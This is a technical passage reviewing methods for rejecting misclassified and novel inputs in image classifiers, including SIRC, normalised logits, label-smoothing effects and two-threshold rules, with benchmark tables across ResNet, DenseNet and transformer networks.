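| Norm, correct against misclassified (AUROC) | 48 | 54 | 37 |
| Norm, correct against novel (AUROC) | 79 | 82 | 64 |
| Novel accepted, MSP | 41.3 | 38.6 | 38.8 |
| Novel accepted, SIRC with MSP and norm | 38.4 | 33.8 | 37.2 |

The DenseNet's mistakes tend to have long feature vectors, so adding the norm to MSP makes those mistakes harder to detect. Under the same normal model as before, with equal weights, adding a score no better than chance would lower the DenseNet's AUROC on mistakes from 90% to 82%, and adding one with an AUROC of 37% would lower it to 75%.

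Reversing the sign of the norm would not help. The reversed score would find some mistakes by ranking short feature vectors higher, but it would also rank novel images higher, because they tend to have short vectors on this network. Neither sign of the norm therefore works for rejecting both mistakes and novel images.

SIRC limits the harm because a long feature vector can remove only the last few percent of the penalty SIRC applies. Combining MSP with the norm lowers AUROC on mistakes by 0.09 points on the DenseNet, similar to the 0.07 and 0.11 on the other two networks. The DenseNet also gains the least on novel images, 1.6 points, so the norm is a poor choice there despite doing little harm. The nearest-neighbour distance is safer, with an AUROC on mistakes between 68% and 72% on all three networks.

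### Starting from something other than MSP

MSP would be the best possible score for finding mistakes if the softmax probabilities were exactly right. Entropy differs from MSP because it also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. Suppose one input has an MSP of 0.6 with the other 0.4 on one class, and a second has an MSP of 0.7 with the other 0.3 spread evenly over 199 classes. Their entropies are 0.67 and 2.20, so entropy ranks the second input as far more doubtful, although its prediction is more likely to be right.

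For novel images, the probability outside the top class is often spread over many classes, which is why entropy detects them better than MSP does. Entropy accepts slightly more mistakes than MSP on all three networks, with gaps of 3.4 points on the MobileNetV2 and 1.5 on the DenseNet-121. Energy accepts between 13 and 18 points more mistakes than MSP on the three networks, so the choice of primary score can matter more than the choice of rule. On the ResNet-50, SIRC with MSP and the residual accepts fewer wrong answers than SIRC with entropy and the residual unless more than about 7% of inputs are novel.

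SIRC+ with MSP and all three secondary scores accepts 52.8% of the ResNet-50's mistakes and 27.8% of the novel images. SIRC with entropy and the residual accepts more of both.

### When softmax confidence is itself unreliable

SIRC keeps the softmax ranking of ordinary inputs, which helps only if that ranking is good. Some very accurate networks rank their mistakes badly. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) tested 84 ready-made ImageNet classifiers. EfficientNet-V2-XL still has an error rate of at least 5% on the predictions it keeps, no matter how many it rejects by MSP. A vision transformer in the same comparison reaches 2% by keeping only its most confident 36% of predictions.

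Their remedy leaves the network unchanged and replaces MSP with a normalised logit. Write v̄ for the mean of an input's logits. The new score is

max_k (v_k − v̄) / (Σ_k |v_k − v̄|^p)^(1/p)

The operator tries a few whole numbers for p on labelled images and picks the one that gives the lowest AURC. With this score, EfficientNet-V2-XL has a 2% error rate on the 55% of predictions it keeps.

The table gives a rescaled AURC for that network and for VGG16, an older and less accurate one. On this scale, 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is random rejection.

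| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Entropy | 0.597 | 0.197 |
| Largest logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Gap between the two largest logits | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Normalised largest logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

Normalising helps the first network a lot and slightly harms the second. Cattelan and Silva found a worthwhile gain on 58 of the 84 classifiers and recommend going back to MSP on the rest. The gains carried over to shifted images of the same classes. For example, a ResNet-50 could accept 59% of moderately corrupted images with the normalised logit, and 52% with MSP, while matching its accuracy on clean images.

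They had expected the cause to be overconfidence, but the networks that gained most were underconfident. An example with 1,000 classes shows how underconfidence can distort the ranking. Input A has one logit of 8 and the rest at 0, so its MSP is 0.75, and the remaining probability is spread thinly over the other 999 classes. Input B has logits of 10 and 8.7 and the rest at 0, so its MSP is 0.76, and most of the remaining probability goes to the second class. MSP therefore ranks B just ahead of A, although only B has a strong competing class. With p = 5, the normalised logit is 1.00 for A and 0.92 for B, because raising the logits to the fifth power makes the small ones negligible but keeps the effect of B's second-largest logit.

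Cattelan and Silva suspected training methods that soften the labels. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) tested one of these, label smoothing, in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*. Label smoothing moves a share s of each training label from the correct class to all classes equally. With s = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the target probability is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for every other. Many ImageNet training recipes use label smoothing because it tends to improve accuracy.

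The researchers trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet, and a third network that labels every pixel of street scenes, changing only the smoothing strength s between runs. Smoothing made MSP worse at rejecting mistakes on all three networks, and stronger smoothing made it worse still. None of the smoothed ImageNet networks could keep a useful share of its predictions at an error rate of 1%.

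They also mixed ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same classes and examined each network's 9,088 most confident predictions, a tenth of the total.

| Smoothing s | Errors on photographs | Errors on sketches | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 74 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% |

Sketches account for most of the extra errors, so smoothing does the most harm on images that the network has learned least well.

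Xia and colleagues explain the damage by comparing the gradients of the two losses. Relative to the ordinary loss, smoothing adds a gradient on the largest logit of

s · (1 − P_error) − s/K

where P_error is the true chance that the prediction is wrong and K is the number of classes. With s = 0.1 and K = 1,000, the extra downward push is 0.095 for a prediction that is right 95% of the time and 0.040 for one that is right 40% of the time. Training therefore suppresses the largest logit more on good predictions than on bad ones. As this account predicts, the smoothed ResNet-50's wrong predictions had larger top logits than its right ones at the same MSP, while the two groups looked alike in the network trained without smoothing.

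Normalising the logits recovers most of the misclassification detection lost to label smoothing and makes little difference for networks trained without smoothing. Xia and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to every logit, which leaves MSP unchanged, lowers the normalised score when all logits are positive. This can't be the whole explanation, because subtracting the mean first cancels any such constant. But inputs A and B above have almost the same MSP and different top logits even after centring, and the normalised score is lower for the input with the larger top logit.

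Energy is therefore a worse starting point for combination rules on a smoothed network, and ViM, NNGuide and CORE all start from it. Energy equals the largest logit minus the logarithm of MSP, so two inputs with the same MSP differ in energy by exactly as much as their top logits differ. If the input with the larger top logit is more often the mistake, energy ranks those mistakes above correct predictions with the same MSP. The feature norm may mislead in the same way, since longer feature vectors tend to produce larger logits.

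SIRC could use the normalised logit instead of MSP. SIRC requires a score with a maximum of 1, and the normalised logit meets this requirement because no entry of a vector can exceed the vector's p-norm. The combination looks promising for modern networks, but it needs testing on novel inputs. Xia and colleagues leave the effect of label smoothing on novelty detection to future work.

### What an operator can check in advance

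Labelled in-distribution images are enough to measure everything in the break-even formula except Δn and q. The primary score is a sensible place to start. Cattelan and Silva needed fewer than 500 labelled images to choose p for an ImageNet network. If the resulting score clearly beats MSP on separate images, the softmax ranking probably needs repair before any blending.

The secondary score needs the test described earlier for SIRC's third assumption. If its AUROC on mistakes is well below 50%, like the DenseNet's 37%, the score is unsuitable for sums and products and a doubtful choice for SIRC. The result for one architecture is weak evidence about another, so the test needs to be repeated for each new network.

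The most useful check compares the finished rule with MSP. The operator sets each threshold to accept 95% of correct predictions, or whatever share the application needs, and measures Δm. Rearranging the break-even formula then gives the improvement on novel inputs that the rule must deliver to pay for itself:

Δn > e · Δm · (1 − q)/q

For the ResNet-50 with 5% novel inputs, SIRC with entropy and the residual must accept 7 percentage points fewer of the novel inputs than MSP. ViM would have to accept 94 points fewer, which is more than twice the share that MSP accepts on average, so an operator can reject ViM for such a system without seeing a novel image.

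The number of validation images limits how small a loss the operator can detect. At an error rate of 19%, 10,000 images contain about 1,900 mistakes, and the measured share of mistakes that are accepted has a standard error of about 1.1 points. With 500 images there are about 95 mistakes and the standard error is 5 points, so the operator can detect ViM's 26-point loss but not SIRC's 2-point loss.

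## Do the gains hold on newer networks, and would two thresholds do better?

SIRC's original tests used only convolutional networks, while many newer image classifiers are transformers. Li and colleagues tested SIRC on both kinds, with the classifier's mistakes and novel images mixed in one test set. They also argue against merging the scores and prefer to give each its own threshold.

### SIRC on a transformer

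The convolutional network was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, with results averaged over three training runs. The transformer was DeiT-B, trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Each network was tested once with novel images similar to its training classes and once with dissimilar ones. For CIFAR-100, the similar images came from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and the dissimilar ones showed handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and places. For ImageNet, the similar images came from SSB-Hard and NINCO, and the dissimilar ones from iNaturalist, OpenImage-O and a texture collection.

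The table gives AURC in thousandths (lower is better). Every accepted novel image counts as an error, as Jaeger and colleagues proposed in 2022. The number of novel images differs between columns, so figures can be compared only within a column.

| Score | ResNet-18, similar | ResNet-18, dissimilar | DeiT-B, similar | DeiT-B, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 202.6 | 368.1 | 241.4 | 98.2 |
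| SIRC, MSP and norm | 199.2 | 355.0 | 244.9 | 102.5 |
| SIRC, MSP and residual | 198.9 | 354.7 | 245.2 | 102.9 |
| SIRC, entropy and norm | 198.5 | 349.5 | 264.1 | 118.8 |
| Plug-in rule, norm | 202.6 | 368.1 | 244.5 | 102.0 |
| Plug-in rule, residual | 199.3 | 357.4 | 245.5 | 102.6 |
| Energy | 205.8 | 345.8 | 355.9 | 214.4 |
| ViM | 270.5 | 359.4 | 299.9 | 139.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 339.5 | 464.7 | 252.5 | 99.2 |

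SIRC with MSP and the feature norm lowered AURC on the ResNet-18 by 1.7% for similar novel images and 3.6% for dissimilar ones, but raised it on DeiT-B by 1.4% and 4.4%. No version of SIRC beat MSP on DeiT-B, and the versions that start from entropy did much worse. The DeiT-B figures come from a single trained model, so they don't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

AURC on a mixed test set doesn't show whether SIRC lost on the classifier's mistakes or on the novel images, so any explanation is a guess. The plug-in rule of Narasimhan and colleagues has a differently shaped boundary and lost about as much with the same two feature scores, which suggests the problem is the norm and the residual rather than SIRC's formula.

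DeiT's training recipe may be responsible, because it includes label smoothing. As described earlier, label smoothing can make energy rank mistakes above correct predictions, and it may do the same to the norm. Energy's poor results on DeiT-B fit this explanation, but Li and colleagues didn't test it.

### Other pretrained networks

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, October 2026) reports results for SIRC on several more networks trained on ImageNet. As in Heng and Soh's main experiments, the test images are shifted but contain no novel classes. The paper tests each network on 77 sets of images. In 75 of them, the images have one of 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise or blur, at one of five strengths. The other two are ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers find hard, and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions.

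The table gives the average excess AURC in thousandths, which is AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ranking.

| Score | ViT-B/16 (transformer) | ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | EfficientNet-B4 (convolutional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 58.2 | 61.4 | 87.5 |
| SIRC, norm | 65.4 | 62.7 | 89.7 |
| SIRC, residual | 60.1 | 59.3 | 83.1 |
| ViM | 128.8 | 94.0 | 123.3 |

With the norm, SIRC did worse than MSP on all five main networks, which also include a ResNet-50 and the Swin-B transformer. With the residual, it did worse on ViT-B/16 but better on the other four. On Swin-B, for example, the residual lowered the excess AURC on ImageNet-R from 128.3 to 110.0. The norm did help on DINOv2, a transformer that learned its features without labels. It raised the average AUROC there from 85.2% to 85.5%, so the failure on DeiT-B doesn't extend to every transformer.

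*VOLTA* (2026), a paper on training losses, is more favourable, describing SIRC as consistently matching or beating MSP across architectures. This is a fair summary of the original experiments, but it does not hold when DeiT-B and ViT-B/16 are included.

On ViT-B/16, the two versions of SIRC did worse than MSP on different corruptions. Adding the norm raised the excess AURC from 51.2 to 67.7 on digital distortions but hardly changed it on noisy images (53.9 to 54.5). Adding the residual raised it from 53.9 to 61.1 on noisy images but hardly changed it on digital distortions. This is probably because SIRC's constants come from ordinary images. If a corruption gives nearly every image an unusual residual, SIRC gives the residual a large weight for correct and wrong predictions alike. The norm may fail in the same way on other corruptions.

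Shin and Kim also tested why feature scores add so little to MSP for detecting mistakes. They varied how a score isolates part of the feature vector, how it measures distance and whether it compares an image with all the training images or only those of the predicted class. On ViT-B/16, restricting the comparison to the predicted class raised the residual score's AUROC by 5.6 points, but the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points on every network once they combined the score with MSP. They conclude that MSP already contains most of the class information in such distances.

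Their own method, CANARY, keeps the restriction because it still helped on natural shifts such as ImageNet-A. It removes the 512 main directions of variation from z and measures the distance from what is left to the 100th nearest training image of the predicted class. It then turns both scores into percentiles. Let s_m be the share of correctly classified validation images with a lower MSP, and s_r the share with a larger distance. The combined score is

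w · ln s_m + (1 − w) · ln s_r

The weight w comes from labelled validation images and was 0.95 for ViT-B/16 and 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4. With w = 0.95, an input with a median MSP and a distance larger than that of 99% of the correct images ranks level with an input of median distance whose MSP is at the 41st percentile. With w = 0.70, it ranks level with one whose MSP is at the 9th percentile.

CANARY matched or beat MSP on 382 of the 385 test sets for the five main networks and lost only slightly on the other three. SIRC with the residual matched or beat MSP on 289. But CANARY's average gain was only 0.4 thousandths on ViT-B/16, compared with 9.5 thousandths on EfficientNet-B4, where MSP ranks mistakes less well. Of two versions of ViT-B/16 that differ only in their fine-tuning, the one with the weaker MSP gained 0.42 points of AUROC and the other gained 0.08. The gain seems to depend more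 on the quality of MSP than on whether the network is a transformer.

### A separate threshold for each score

Li and colleagues accept an input only if its novelty score passes one threshold and its confidence score passes another. Suppose the lion and tiger network requires an MSP of at least 0.8 and a residual of at most 0.5. It accepts the ordinary lion, with an MSP of 0.88 and a residual of 0.2. It rejects the misclassified lion in shadow because its MSP is 0.52, and the aeroplane because its residual is 6. The two scores don't need a common scale, and a slightly larger residual doesn't change the decision on an image still within the limit.

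The boundary is a corner made of one vertical and one horizontal line, so a low value of one score can't make up for a high value of the other. Suppose the rule accepts inputs with r up to 0.3 and g up to 2, and the chance of a correct answer follows the earlier formula, (1 − r)/(1 + kg), with k = 0.25. The rule then accepts an input with r = 0.29 and g = 1.9, which has a 48% chance of a correct answer, but rejects one with r = 0.01 and g = 2.1, which has a 65% chance. With the straight-line boundary, the second input would rank above the first.

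Li and colleagues propose two measures for the rule, where DS stands for "double scoring". **DS-F1** combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are in-distribution and correctly classified. Recall is the number of those inputs divided by the number of all in-distribution inputs, so it can't exceed the classifier's accuracy. DS-F1 is the highest value of

2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

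over all pairs of thresholds. For the ResNet-18, which is right on 77.3% of its test images, even a perfect filter would get only 87.2%.

**DS-AURC** extends AURC to pairs of thresholds. Many pairs accept the same share of in-distribution inputs, so DS-AURC takes the pair with the lowest error rate at each share. It then averages those error rates over all shares.

The next table gives DS-AURC in thousandths, with MSP as the confidence score and various novelty scores.

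| Novelty score | ResNet-18, similar | ResNet-18, dissimilar | DeiT-B, similar | DeiT-B, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MSP alone, AURC) | 202.6 | 368.1 | 241.4 | 98.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 201.8 | 355.1 | 226.2 | 77.3 |
| Neighbours | 197.3 | 334.7 | 229.3 | 79.1 |
| ViM | 198.4 | 321.1 | 231.7 | 81.9 |
| Energy | 198.0 | 342.0 | 240.8 | 97.8 |
| GradNorm | 201.1 | 365.7 | 240.8 | 97.8 |

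Adding a Mahalanobis threshold on DeiT-B lowers DS-AURC by 6% on similar novel images and by 21% on dissimilar ones. DS-F1 barely changes, rising from 70.55 to 70.56 on similar images and from 79.05 to 79.26 on dissimilar ones. The second threshold therefore makes almost no difference at the acceptance rate where MSP has its best F1, so the DS-AURC gain must come from other acceptance rates.

On the ResNet-18 with similar novel images, the best pair in the table reaches 197.3, but SIRC with entropy and the norm reaches 198.5 with a single threshold. The two-threshold rule's larger advantage on DeiT-B could come from the rule or from the feature score, because Li and colleagues tested SIRC only with the norm and the residual, while the two-threshold rule gained most with the Mahalanobis and neighbour distances. Testing SIRC with the Mahalanobis distance on DeiT-B would show which one accounts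 for the difference.

### Thresholds chosen with hindsight

Li and colleagues write that two thresholds consistently outperform one, but their measures guarantee that the best pair does at least as well as the best single threshold. A single MSP threshold is the same as a pair whose novelty threshold rejects nothing, so the search over all pairs includes every single-threshold rule. Li and colleagues prove that the pair can't do worse, and their proof holds for any second score, including random numbers.

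Suppose a test set has two correct predictions with MSPs of 0.90 and 0.80 and a mistake with an MSP of 0.85. If the system accepts two of the three, MSP alone accepts the mistake, for an error rate of 50%. If each image also gets a random second score, the mistake has the lowest one a third of the time, and a threshold on that score then rejects it and accepts both correct predictions. The rest of the time, the best pair of thresholds does as well as MSP alone.

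Luck of this kind adds little on large test sets. GradNorm alone has an AURC of 532 on DeiT-B with similar images, and adding it as a second score lowered MSP's AURC by only 0.7. A larger concern is that choosing the best pair of thresholds requires knowing the novel images. An operator using one score can set its threshold on ordinary data, because the share of in-distribution inputs to accept determines it. With two scores, many pairs of thresholds accept the same share, and finding the best one requires novel images. DS-AURC uses the best pairs on the test images, chosen separately for the similar and dissimilar sets.

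Li and colleagues ran one fairer check, on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. They chose the thresholds on validation images, with CIFAR-10 as the novel set. They then applied those thresholds to test images, with MNIST handwritten digits as the novel set. The novelty score was ReAct, which caps unusually large activations in z before computing energy. The table gives F1 in percent.

| | MSP threshold only | ReAct threshold only | Both |
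|---|---|---|---|
| Best thresholds for CIFAR-10 | 31.5 | 31.7 | 33.2 |
| The same thresholds on MNIST | 24.4 | 24.9 | 26.0 |
| Best thresholds for MNIST | 27.2 | 30.3 | 31.9 |

When the novel images changed, two thresholds still did best, beating ReAct alone by 1.1 points. The lead would have been 1.6 points if the thresholds had been chosen on the new images. But choosing them on the wrong images lowered the pair's result by 5.9 points, several times what the second threshold gained. The best MSP threshold in the pair was 0.93 for CIFAR-10 and 0.37 for MNIST. This was one test of one pair of scores, with no error bars and no comparison with SIRC or any other merged score.

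An operator could set both thresholds without novel images by choosing a novelty threshold that rejects 1% of correct predictions. If the two scores are independent among correct predictions, an MSP threshold that accepts 96% of them then keeps about 95% overall. This pair of thresholds may not be the best one, but it limits the harm from a useless novelty score.

One set of results contradicts the study's own definitions. The same inputs pass both thresholds whichever score counts as the novelty score, so swapping the roles shouldn't change DS-AURC. On the ResNet-18 with similar images, however, Li and colleagues report 198 with MSP as the confidence score and ViM as the novelty score, and 673 with the roles swapped. The second figure is also much worse than the result for MSP alone, which their proof rules out. This would make sense if the search for the confidence threshold covered only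 values between 0 and 1, which suits MSP but not ViM. These figures don't support their conclusion that novelty detectors can make poor confidence scores. The main results all use MSP as the confidence score, so this error wouldn't affect them.

For a more recent transformer, DINOv3 ViT-L/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet, they report only two-threshold results. Adding ReAct to MSP lowered DS-AURC from 168.3 to 146.4 on similar images and from 48.1 to 39.3 on dissimilar ones. Their training recipe, SURE+, which uses mixed images and averages the network's weights over time, lowered DS-AURC for MSP alone to 156.0 and 38.1, partly because accuracy rose from 86.9% to 88.5%. On dissimilar images, SURE+ therefore improved MSP slightly more than adding ReAct did.

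### The minimum, multiple testing and learned regions

Taking the smaller of two scores is a special case of the two-threshold rule. The minimum is at least t exactly when both scores are at least t, so both thresholds move together and only one number remains to be set. Cheng, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Unified Classification and Rejection*, built such a rule into a classifier with its own training method. Each class has a centre in feature space, and its logit falls as z moves away from the centre. The training treats each class as a yes-or-no question, so the network can answer "no" to all of them. Combining the answers gives a softmax with an extra "novel" class whose logit is always 0:

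p_i = exp(v_i) / (1 + Σ_k exp(v_k)) and p_novel = 1 / (1 + Σ_k exp(v_k))

The acceptance score is either 1 − p_novel or the largest p_i plus a small constant, whichever is smaller. The largest p_i equals the ordinary MSP times (1 − p_novel), so it cannot exceed 1 − p_novel. Without the constant, the score would always equal the largest p_i.

Cheng and colleagues tested this rule separately on misclassified inputs and novel ones. In each row of the table, the first figure is for ordinary training with MSP and the second is for their training with the minimum rule. DeiT-S is a smaller version of DeiT-B, used here with 500 ImageNet classes.

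| | Accuracy (%) | Novelty AUROC (%) | Excess AURC on mistakes (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.0 / 95.1 | 91.6 / 94.7 | 4.1 / 3.4 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 75.8 / 78.6 | 76.6 / 81.5 | 33.9 / 42.2 |
| DeiT-S, ImageNet-500 | 84.1 / 86.1 | 86.4 / 90.7 | 23.7 / 24.3 |

Novelty detection improved in all three cases, but the ranking of mistakes got clearly worse on CIFAR-100 and slightly worse on the transformer. The training seems to matter more than the rule, since replacing the minimum with the largest yes-or-no probability on another network lowered novelty AUROC by at most 0.6 points and hardly changed the AURC on mistakes.

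Multiple testing can set a separate threshold for each score without novel images. Each score becomes a p-value, the share of reference images that look at least as unusual. To reject at most 5% of ordinary inputs with two scores, the Bonferroni rule rejects an input if either p-value is below 2.5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule also rejects it if both are below 5%, which catches inputs that are moderately unusual on both scores. If the reference images include the classifier's mistakes, the rule treats mistakes as ordinary inputs and becomes a pure novelty detector. CANARY's percentiles are also p-values, but they use only correctly classified images as the reference, and Shin and Kim tested them on misclassified inputs.

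A system could instead learn the accepted region by training a small classifier on the two scores. Because labelled mistakes are easier to collect than novel images, the classifier would learn mainly how much the feature score helps detect mistakes. CANARY learns such a region with a single parameter, the weight w, which was 0.95 on five of the nine ImageNet networks, putting almost all the weight on MSP. Novel images might justify a much larger weight on the feature score, but a validation set without any can't show this.
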